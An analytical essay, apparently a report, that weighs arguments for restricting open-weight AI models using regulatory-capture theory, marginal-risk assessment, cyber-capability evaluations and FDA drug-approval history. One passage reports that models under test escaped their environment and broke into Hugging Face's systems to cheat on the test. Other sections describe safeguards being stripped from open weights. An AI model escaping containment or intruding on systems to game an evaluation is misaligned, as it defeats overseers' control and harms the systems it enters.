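Suppose a business budgets $1 million a year for AI, $600,000 for model fees and $400,000 for processors. If a free model works equally well, the business can spend the whole $1 million on processors. Bill Wong, a research fellow at Info-Tech Research Group, told The Daily Upside that Nvidia's support for open models leaves business customers with "more money for hardware". The article adds that open models take away money that closed labs could use to design their own chips and depend less on Nvidia.

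The example exaggerates Nvidia's gain, because closed labs spend much of their income on computing power. Nvidia gains overall only if its extra processor sales to users of free models exceed its lost sales to closed labs. Similarly, an incumbent gains from safety rules only if the benefit exceeds its compliance costs.

Nvidia also cares which open-weight models people use. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article about Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Super, points out that Chinese open-weight models increasingly run well on other companies' chips. Nemotron gives developers a reason to stay with Nvidia's chips. Digitimes similarly argues that open models tuned for Nvidia's hardware could strengthen the company's hold on the market. A ban on models designed for Huawei's chips would therefore hurt Nvidia less than a ban on all open weights, and might even help it.

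### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle joined the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators economics, but found that many already knew a good deal about it and that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly rules.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) used a story about laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain how groups with different motives can support the same rule. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. The two groups did not have to meet or agree on anything else. People who believe in a rule's purpose and firms that profit from it can together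 be called a mixed coalition.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle returned to the theory and emphasised the details of rules. A Baptist might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger would support only a ban on selling, because he wanted fewer competitors and just as many drinkers. Yandle's best example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install costly scrubbers, devices that clean exhaust gas, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because power companies could no longer avoid the expense by buying cleaner coal from the West.

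Susan Dudley, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, saw something similar in the 1980s. Her *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) describes the Hazardous Waste Treatment Council, a group of waste-treatment companies that the press often called "the good industry" because it wanted stricter rules. The council opposed standards based on the risk of each kind of waste, which would have let some waste go untreated. It wanted an absolute ban on disposing of untreated waste on land, which would send all the waste to companies like its members. Environmentalists wanted the ban too, and the Environmental Protection Agency eventually issued it.

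Yandle and his grandson Adam Smith, also an economist, distinguished four types of coalition in a 2014 book with the same title as the original article.

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | A firm makes the moral argument itself | An industry seeks limits on imports, saying they protect consumers from shoddy goods |
| Non-cooperative | Both groups pursue the same rule separately | Bootleggers and Baptists support Sunday closing |
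| Cooperative | A firm directly supports the campaigners | Waste-treatment companies join an environmental group in a lawsuit |
| Coordinated | Politicians assemble the coalition | The White House wins over both health companies and activists for the Affordable Care Act |

The boundaries between the types are loose. The book, as quoted in Carolina Journal, treats the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, as a coordinated effort in which President Obama kept changing the plan to win industry support. But Sloboda (2017), in a review titled *Bootleggers and Baptists*, lists the same law as cooperative. He also describes the non-cooperative type differently, as a split within one group that leads part of it to side with the other group.

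The covert type is the hardest to apply to AI because "covert" implies that the moral argument is a disguise. A closed lab that warns about open weights is making a moral argument it stands to profit from, but its leaders may also believe it, in which case the company is both bootlegger and Baptist.

### Why a mixed coalition is not proof of capture

Stigler's theory explained why an industry might get the rules it wanted but, as Dudley points out, not why politicians so often justify those rules by appealing to the public interest. Yandle answered that voters would object to a law that openly enriched a few companies. The Baptists supply a reason voters can accept, and the bootleggers supply money. Yandle called this a footnote to the work of Stigler and Peltzman.

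Unlike capture, which requires industry to have moved policy away from the public interest, a mixed coalition needs only two kinds of supporters. It can support a good rule or fail to get any rule at all. In a review for the Independent Institute, the economist Art Carden recounts a failed coalition that Smith and Yandle describe. In nineteenth-century London, the Salvation Army's campaign against alcohol hurt the pubs, while its street preaching drew members away from Methodist churches. Publicans and Methodists both opposed the Salvation Army through local government, and lost.

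The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory to AI safety. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns, but argues that their alliance can produce rules that favour incumbents and do the same harm to consumers and innovation as direct industry lobbying. The warning is reasonable, but whether such a rule is justified also depends on how much harm it prevents.

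Yandle describes how the timber company Weyerhaeuser profited from protection of the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules protected the owl's habitat in the Pacific Northwest. Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the rules closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly earnings rose 81 percent in a year, to $86.6 million. The case fits the condition ΔR > ΔC very well, but the profits don't show whether the owl needed the forest, which would take research on the owl itself.

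Support from sincere allies is not a reliable guide to a rule's merits either. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, joined the waste-treatment companies in suing the government for not listing used oil as hazardous. The Environmental Protection Agency had declined to list it because its analysis suggested that listing would reduce recycling. If that analysis was right, the group was sincerely seeking a listing that would have harmed the environment. An AI safety group could make the same kind of mistake about open weights, and so could a researcher who sincerely believes that publishing them is safe.

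### The two coalitions in AI

In the dispute over open weights, each side combines principled arguments with commercial interests.

| Group | Usual position on restricting the strongest open weights | Main public argument | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | For | Nobody can recall a dangerous model | Influence |
| Security officials | For | Hostile states and criminals could use it | Authority |
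| Closed labs | For some restrictions | Safeguards need a developer in control | Fewer cheap competitors |
| Open-science researchers | Against | Outsiders must be able to study models | Access for their own work |
| Start-ups | Against | Small firms need affordable models | Lower costs |
| Chip and cloud firms | Mostly against | Open models spread innovation | More demand for computing |

Everyone in the table has some interest in the outcome. Carden wanted Smith and Yandle to say more about bootleggers who seek status and power instead of money, a description that could fit officials, campaigners or researchers. Still, a safety group that gains influence from a ban has less money at stake than a lab whose customers would otherwise use a free model.

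Security arguments can also contain commercial ones. Stout reports that when the US government accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that "open source is not open season on American IP". A government might make this complaint about intellectual property even if the model were harmless. Stout also says that a ban would give a small group of American firms a legally protected advantage. That is plausible, but it does not show how dangerous a future open-weight model might be.

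Supporters of open weights have their own ties to industry. Nvidia says it funds many open-source foundations and serves on their governing boards. This resembles Smith and Yandle's cooperative type, though the foundations might have held the same views without Nvidia's help. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described open models as essential for students, scientists and start-ups. Those groups do benefit from open models, and Nvidia also gains because it sells the processors they use.

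Companies also change sides as their products change. OpenAI released its first open model in five years in August 2025, and Gizmodo reported that Meta, long the leading American publisher of open weights, was considering switching to proprietary models. If Meta switched, the theory predicts that it would become less enthusiastic about exemptions that protect open weights. If a company kept defending an exemption it no longer used, that would be some evidence against a purely commercial explanation.

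Which companies support a rule also depends on what it requires. In November 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had all agreed to let governments test their models before release. Meta was already publishing weights, but testing did not threaten that practice as a monitoring duty would have. The agreement was also non-binding, so it committed the companies to very little.

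Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the high fixed cost of training the most capable models favours a few large producers, who might lobby for rules that keep new firms out. In their account, open models reduce this concentration but increase the risk of misuse. Concentration might also make safety easier, because companies under less competitive pressure can release models more slowly. An official could therefore accept much of the evidence from both coalitions and still have to decide how much concentration to accept in exchange for greater safety.

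### Does the theory explain anything?

Every regulation benefits someone, and nearly every beneficiary can find an ally who supports the law on principle. If all laws have such bootleggers and Baptists, finding them behind an AI bill does not distinguish it from any other law. Yandle himself wrote that once people understand the theory, "They are everywhere." His colleague Richard McKenzie recalls in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* that economists used to ask what was wrong with the argument, because it seemed "too neat and settled".

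Carden's review unintentionally shows that almost any law would have Baptists if a few members of an audience were enough to count. Smith and Yandle called the 2008 bank bailout the work of "a bootlegger without a Baptist", which ought to make it an exception to the pattern. Carden was unconvinced because some older people at a talk he gave had defended bailouts, saying they could not afford to wait out a recession.

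One testable prediction of the theory is that mixed coalitions should win more often than one group alone. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl tested this on local campaigns to legalise alcohol sales in Arkansas, using the financial reports that campaign groups had to file. He writes in an article for the Cato Institute that the opponents were often churches and the liquor stores of neighbouring counties where sales were already legal.

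Supporters of legalising alcohol sales needed signatures from 38 percent of registered voters to hold a vote, which they were then almost certain to win, so their opponents' best chance was to challenge the signatures in court. In Sharp County in 2008, church-backed opponents raised about $18,000 and a committee funded by liquor sellers raised about $56,000. They spent nearly all of it on legal fees and kept the question off the ballot. In 2012 the liquor sellers stayed out. The churches raised about $11,000, spent most of it on advertising and lost. Of the 11 counties that legalised sales between 2006 and 2020, only one had faced a large campaign by liquor stores.

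These results support part of Yandle's theory. Churches usually lost without the liquor stores' money, but a rich donor with no stake in alcohol might have helped them just as much. The stores may also have spent money mainly where they expected to win. The records contain little evidence on whether the stores needed the churches, which the theory also requires. Horpedahl could not explain why the Sharp County coalition did not form again in 2012.

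Yandle's predictions about the details of rules are more useful for AI, because officials can check them against drafts and amendments. He expected bootleggers to favour rules that require particular technologies, hold newcomers to stricter standards and exempt existing producers. A closed lab with commercial motives should therefore prefer a rule that requires control over users to one that sets a limit on harm and lets developers choose how to meet it. It should also welcome an exemption for models already on sale. Safety groups should object to that exemption if the existing models are just as dangerous, and want tests to cover the models that closed labs use internally.

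Supporters of open weights will probably disagree among themselves. Many researchers want training data and code as well as weights, while a start-up may need only the weights, so a law that protected only the publication of weights could satisfy the start-up but disappoint the researchers. If lawmakers offered to keep publication legal but required cloud companies to monitor how customers use the models, researchers might accept the compromise and cloud companies might fight it. A ban limited to Chinese models would divide the coalition differently. Amazon could gain users for Ergo, while start-ups that had built products on Kimi would have to replace it.

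If these disputes never appeared, the theory would fail where it is easiest to test. For example, closed labs might support strict tests of their own internal models and oppose exemptions that favoured them. Commercial interest would then explain their position poorly, even though they had sincere allies and stood to gain from weaker competition.

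## Marginal risk: judging the safety argument apart from who makes it

People with opposite interests can make the same claim about open-weight models. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, Amodei wrote that guardrails are very difficult to apply to these models. The security writer Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, opposes a ban on foreign open-weight models but agrees that people can easily remove their safeguards. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Researchers can test whether safeguards can be removed, and the result doesn't depend on who made the claim.

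An accusation of capture also depends on how large the danger is, because the main benefit of restricting open weights is preventing harm. Suppose two analysts agree that a closed lab shaped a burdensome restriction. The one who thinks open-weight models add almost no danger will call it strong capture. The other, who expects such a model to help start a pandemic, may call it weak capture or a good rule.

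### Six steps for assessing a release

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models, older open models and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it, adapted from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how.

1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency need different kinds of help.
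2. **Existing risk.** Estimate how much of this harm would occur without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Added risk.** Look for evidence that open models make the harm worse than a stated baseline.
5. **Ease of defence.** Consider how people could respond, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on.

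Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, using the evidence they had in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had free tools | People already used Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
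| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms removed known images |
| Added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Amateurs could depict a chosen person, and had already harmed victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders could use the same models | Difficult, because the models ran on an ordinary phone |
| Main assumption | Defenders would keep better access to the best tools | People would go on misusing models already released |

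They judged the added risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. But they did not recommend restricting image models in general, because it was no longer feasible to stop the spread of models that ran on a phone. They favoured action against models built specifically to make sexual images and against people who distributed the images. Even a high marginal risk therefore does not settle which rule to adopt.

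They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had increased the danger to society, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Some of the paper's authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, all of which had a stake in open release. Their jobs are no better a reason to reject the six steps than Amodei's job is a reason to reject Anthropic's warnings. The paper also states the limits of its method, which does not weigh the risks of a release against the benefits and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

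### What has changed since 2024

An executive order required the US Commerce Department to report to the president on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024 and, like Kapoor and colleagues, focused on marginal risk. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, compare it with specified thresholds and be ready to act.

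Both documents describe models that are now obsolete. Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about software flaws assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever measured, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

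Open-weight models have improved too. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Officials can still follow the six steps, but they need new answers to replace those from 2024.

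### The case for restriction

The safety argument for restricting a powerful open-weight model has five premises:

1. The model can give substantial help with a serious attack.
2. Anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards.
3. The developer cannot monitor how people use it.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. The ability helps attackers more than defenders, or helps them sooner.

The safety argument can't rest only on developers losing control of a model once they release its weights, because a weak model does little harm even without safeguards. A strong model may be worth releasing if it helps defenders more than attackers.

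#### Capability

The best public evidence on capability is about hacking. In July 2026, just before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 recent flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious result is an attack that can run any code on the target's machine. The American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

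The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run network would be harder to attack.

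These results were soon out of date. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81 percent. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the new model did about as well as a leading closed model from June when tested on three new simulated networks with stronger security. A policymaker who relied on the July evaluation would have badly underestimated the model that Moonshot published in November.

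But attackers need more than a capable model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that someone using GLM-5.3's Firefox attack would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and had been public for over a month with little evidence of disaster. Lambert became more nervous after "Black October", when researchers disclosed many critical flaws in common software, but still expected expensive repair work rather than collapse.

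A month is a short time to look for harm, because victims may not discover an intrusion until much later. The large number of disclosures is also hard to interpret, because defenders use AI to find flaws too.

#### Safeguards and control

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't remove its ability to carry them out, and AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse the training easily. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

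Closed models also have imperfect safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe. Looking for software flaws is often legitimate, so a company that monitors its users may struggle to tell a criminal from a security team.

If a closed lab blocks both, defenders lose help they need. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with their safeguards turned off escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but their safeguards got in the way because the analysis involved sending real attack commands to the models. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and, Uren reports, went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days.

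In this case, the models that did the damage were closed and the defenders needed an open one. Closed labs can reduce the problem by placing fewer restrictions on trusted defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI already run programmes that give selected security firms and researchers access to advanced models. But a company that needs help within hours may not have been selected in advance.

The inability to monitor or recall a model matters most for dangers that nobody foresaw, because tests before release would not have looked for them. But permanent copies also let outside researchers inspect the model for faults and repeat experiments that would be impossible if a company had retired it. AISI's own Model Transparency team depends on open weights for some of its safety research.

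#### Removing dangerous training data

Developers can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the weights, which would leave less for anyone to unlock. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that broader training had also made the model better at hacking, because security material was mixed in with the general data and practice tasks. Moonshot removed that material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

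These cuts doubled the failure rate in Moonshot's test, but the released model still solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts. Moonshot said it aimed to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's comparison with a closed model from June is consistent with that.

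Filtering may work better in biology, where some attacks depend on specialised knowledge that general training data would not supply. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training small models. The filtered models largely resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt. The models had about 7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3.1 Pro's, so the method may not work as well in frontier models. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have done related research on training models in modules, which Amodei has called promising for open weights.

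#### Attack and defence

Supporters of open weights often argue that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and worries most about biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials. Amodei argues that defending a population would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

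Software is easier to defend because a company can distribute a fix to millions of users within days, whereas nothing can protect people from a new virus that quickly. The Firefox attacks exploited the delay before users received the fix. Browser makers could shorten that delay without any restriction on models.

So the imbalance between attack and defence is easier to believe in biology, but there is less public evidence that models have the necessary ability. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people little more access to information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, so defences could be stronger at later steps in making a weapon. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders.

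Those studies tested much weaker models than today's. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and CAISI found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. Neither result shows whether the model would help someone make a weapon they otherwise could not make. Researchers could test this by giving harmless tasks that require the same skills to people who have the model and to similar people who have only a search engine or a closed model with its safeguards on.

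### What a short lag implies

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), published for Epoch AI in October, based its estimate of six to seven months on GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests and models, so the figures don't show that the gap widened after July. AISI's December results suggest that it stayed about the same.

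Raschka's estimate of a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro concerns general ability. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public data, but by eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open-weight models have tuned them, deliberately or not, to the public tests.

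A short lag between closed and open models implies that open release adds little danger only if attackers can already use the same abilities in the closed models. When AISI and CAISI compared American models with Kimi K3, they turned off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the versions available to the public. The scores therefore show what the closed models can do, which may be much more than a criminal with an ordinary account can get from them.

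A simple formula shows how much depends on the safeguards. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one and no other open-weight model does. Let h be the monthly harm that attackers would cause if they could use the ability freely and nobody had prepared for it. Let s be the share of attacks that the closed model's safeguards prevent, and d the share of the remaining harm that new defences prevent. Before the open release, the monthly harm is (1 − s)(1 − d)h. Afterwards it is (1 − d)h. The release therefore adds

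s(1 − d)h.

Suppose, using invented figures, that h is 100 and new defences prevent half the harm. If the closed model's safeguards stop 90 percent of attacks, the open release adds 45 units of harm a month. If they stop only 20 percent, it adds 10. A closed lab that claims to have strong safeguards therefore strengthens the case that an equally capable open release would add danger. If it admits that its safeguards often fail, it weakens that case and raises doubts about its own product.

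GPT-5.5 shows how hard it is to estimate these quantities. Epoch AI reports that sceptics argue GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, but its launch caused no catastrophe. The ability may have been less dangerous than Anthropic feared (a low h), or OpenAI's safeguards may have worked (a high s). These explanations have opposite implications for open weights. GLM-5.3 offers a better test because nobody can enforce safeguards on private copies, so researchers should look for its use in real attacks.

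A lower price can also make an open model more dangerous than a closed model of equal ability. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which made about as much progress. An attacker with a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2, although defenders could also run more checks for the same money.

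A short lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, which lowers d. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believes anyone can keep powerful hacking models away from malicious users. If the alliance is right, a restriction could at best delay their access. Its value would depend on how many months it added and on whether hospitals, software companies and others used those months to repair their systems.

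The result also depends on which older models count as the baseline. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same hacking test, slightly more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. On that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download. But if officials compare each new model only with the last one, they could approve many small increases that add up to a large one. They can guard against this by also comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date, such as March 2026, the month before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

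## Drug approval: incumbents protected with and without capture

Officials who licensed the publication of model weights would, like American drug regulators since 1938, have to decide before release whether a product was too dangerous, with much of the evidence supplied by companies with money at stake. Drug approval has helped large, established firms, as Stigler's theory would predict, but some of that help could arise even if no company influenced the regulator. Drug companies have made hundreds of safety claims against competitors' products, and researchers have counted how many the regulator accepted.

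### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 an American company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. According to Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the act required manufacturers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and let them sell it after sixty days unless the agency objected. The FDA could not demand proof that the drug worked, and practically nobody supervised tests on patients.

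Thalidomide exposed the second gap. The sedative caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she considered the testing inadequate. But 1,200 American doctors had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, including at least 624 pregnant women, and ten deformed babies were born to women who got it from American sources. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

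The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required companies to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, and generally to obtain the patients' consent. Companies also had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and get FDA approval before selling it. Thalidomide was an effective sedative but a dangerous one, so the disaster that got the law passed was a poor argument for requiring proof that drugs work, which was one of the law's most expensive requirements. That requirement needed its own justification, such as the harm to patients who take a useless drug instead of a good one.

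Seidman illustrates the growing burden with four drug applications from Parke-Davis, which ran to 27 pages in 1938, 430 in 1958, 12,370 in 1962, and about 72,000 in 1968. The applications were for different drugs, and the jump by 1962 probably came too early for the new law to have caused it.

### What the 1962 law cost

In 1973, three years before his theory of regulation appeared, Sam Peltzman published a study of the amendments. He found that companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He attributed the fall to the amendments.

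The missing drugs might have been useless, in which case patients lost nothing. Peltzman tested this with data on prices and market shares. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand for new drugs shortly after their introduction with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective drugs.

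Seidman reports estimates that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year that they would have spent on ineffective drugs. It also cost them $300–400 million a year in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million in higher prices from weaker competition. The estimated net loss was therefore $250–350 million a year.

Peltzman's method assumes that doctors find out within four years whether a drug works. Seidman explains that they may not, because they neither take the drugs nor pay for them and can learn little from their own patients without a large controlled experiment. If doctors kept prescribing a useless drug, Peltzman's method would count it as a good one.

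Peltzman's treatment of safety was even less certain. He compared the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the cost of delaying major new treatments, but nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent or how many treatments it would delay. Drug discovery could also have slowed for reasons other than the law, for instance if researchers had already found the easy drugs.

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) helps with that last problem by using trends in British research productivity to separate the effect of FDA regulation from changes that affected drug companies everywhere. Thomas, who also co-wrote the study of "predation" through workplace and environmental rules, measured firms' size by their research spending. Regulation severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American firms. The largest firms apparently benefited, because weaker competition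 increased their sales.

The largest firms therefore seem to have met the condition for profiting from a costly rule, ΔR > ΔC. But the 1962 law is probably not an example of capture. Its sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, had led hostile hearings into the industry's prices and alleged monopolies, and the law would probably have failed without thalidomide. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires action and intent by the industry, and large firms' later gains are not evidence of either.

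### How a neutral regulator can favour incumbents

The FDA might still have favoured large firms when it applied the law. Studies had found that it approved drugs faster for companies with more employees and more previous applications. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, used a mathematical model to show that this could happen even if every firm had the same political influence and made equally safe drugs.

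The regulator in the model does not know a drug's danger, μ, which is the number of people it would harm in a given period. It learns by watching harm accumulate in trials:

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where X is the harm observed by time t, z is random variation and σ is the size of that variation. A safe drug can have a bad run of results, and a dangerous one can have a good run. The regulator's remaining uncertainty about μ is

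S(t) = 1 / (1/v + t/σ²),

where v is its uncertainty before the review starts. S falls as the review goes on.

Approval brings the regulator a political benefit, A, because patients want the drug. But if the drug hurts people, the regulator's reputation suffers, and withdrawing the drug does not repair the damage. The regulator therefore waits even after the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, in case more evidence changes its mind. It approves the drug when its estimate of the danger falls to

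δA − (the value of waiting),

where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. The value of waiting rises with S. Nothing in this rule depends on a company's donations, lobbying or friendships.

#### Familiar firms

Part of a drug's danger depends on how careful its maker is, and the regulator learns about that from the maker's earlier drugs. Suppose the regulator's uncertainty is 1 about a typical drug and 1 about a new firm, so v is 2. In Carpenter's equations, once a firm has four approved drugs, the regulator's uncertainty about the firm falls to 0.2, so v is 1.2. If σ² is 1, then after one unit of review time S is 0.67 for the new firm's drug and 0.55 for the familiar firm's. If nothing else differs, the value of waiting is proportional to S², so it is about a third lower for the familiar firm, which can expect a faster approval.

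A familiar firm can keep this advantage despite a poor record. Even if its drugs have been somewhat more dangerous than average, it may get faster approval than an unknown firm with identical trial results, because the regulator knows what to expect from it. This holds only up to a point, and mainly for drugs that would get approval early in a review.

#### Early entrants

The first company to treat a disease has another advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a working drug stop pressing the regulator for more. If drugs for a disease arrive in order, the political benefit of approving drug number N is proportional to

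L · γ_N · (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂) … (1 − γ_{N−1}),

where L is the number of patients and γ is the share of them that each drug cures. (The full model also allows for drugs that the regulator expects to see later.) Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and every drug for it cures half of those who take it. The first drug helps 50,000 people, the second adds 25,000 and the third 12,500. The regulator has less reason to hurry each time.

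A later drug can be better than the first and still wait longer for approval. If the second drug cured 60 percent of patients, it would add 30,000 cures, fewer than the first drug's 50,000. A large enough improvement would reverse the order. Large companies benefit from this pattern if they can afford to enter new markets first. They also survive slow reviews more easily than a start-up with one product and impatient investors.

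#### Telling the model from capture

Capture theory also predicts that large and early firms will do well, so Carpenter looked for predictions that would distinguish the two explanations. If familiarity explains the advantage of size, that advantage should shrink or disappear among firms with the same number of past applications. The advantage of early entrants should depend on how well patients have organised, whereas capture theory predicts that it depends on how well producers have.

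Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested the second prediction on 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and eventually approved by the FDA. Later entrants waited longer, and an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of expected review. This pattern seemed to depend heavily on characteristics of the disease but not on those of the firm. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the FDA was responding to patients and that capture was a poor explanation. The pattern also appeared stronger after the 1962 amendments.

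The study covers only drugs that won approval, so it cannot show whether the FDA treated early and late entrants differently in rejecting drugs. It also doesn't rule out capture elsewhere in the agency. In Carpenter's model, a firm with political influence gains even more from being early, so both explanations can be true.

An office that licensed open-weight models could develop the same bias. After reviewing ten models from one company, its staff would know how reliable that company's tests were. They would take longer to review a new developer's first model, even if nobody had lobbied against it. Replacing the staff or banning contact with industry would not solve the problem. Carpenter warns that insulating an agency from politics does not make it treat large and small firms alike. Anything that helped officials learn about newcomers faster, such as a public testing service, would be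 more useful.

### Safety petitions against generic drugs

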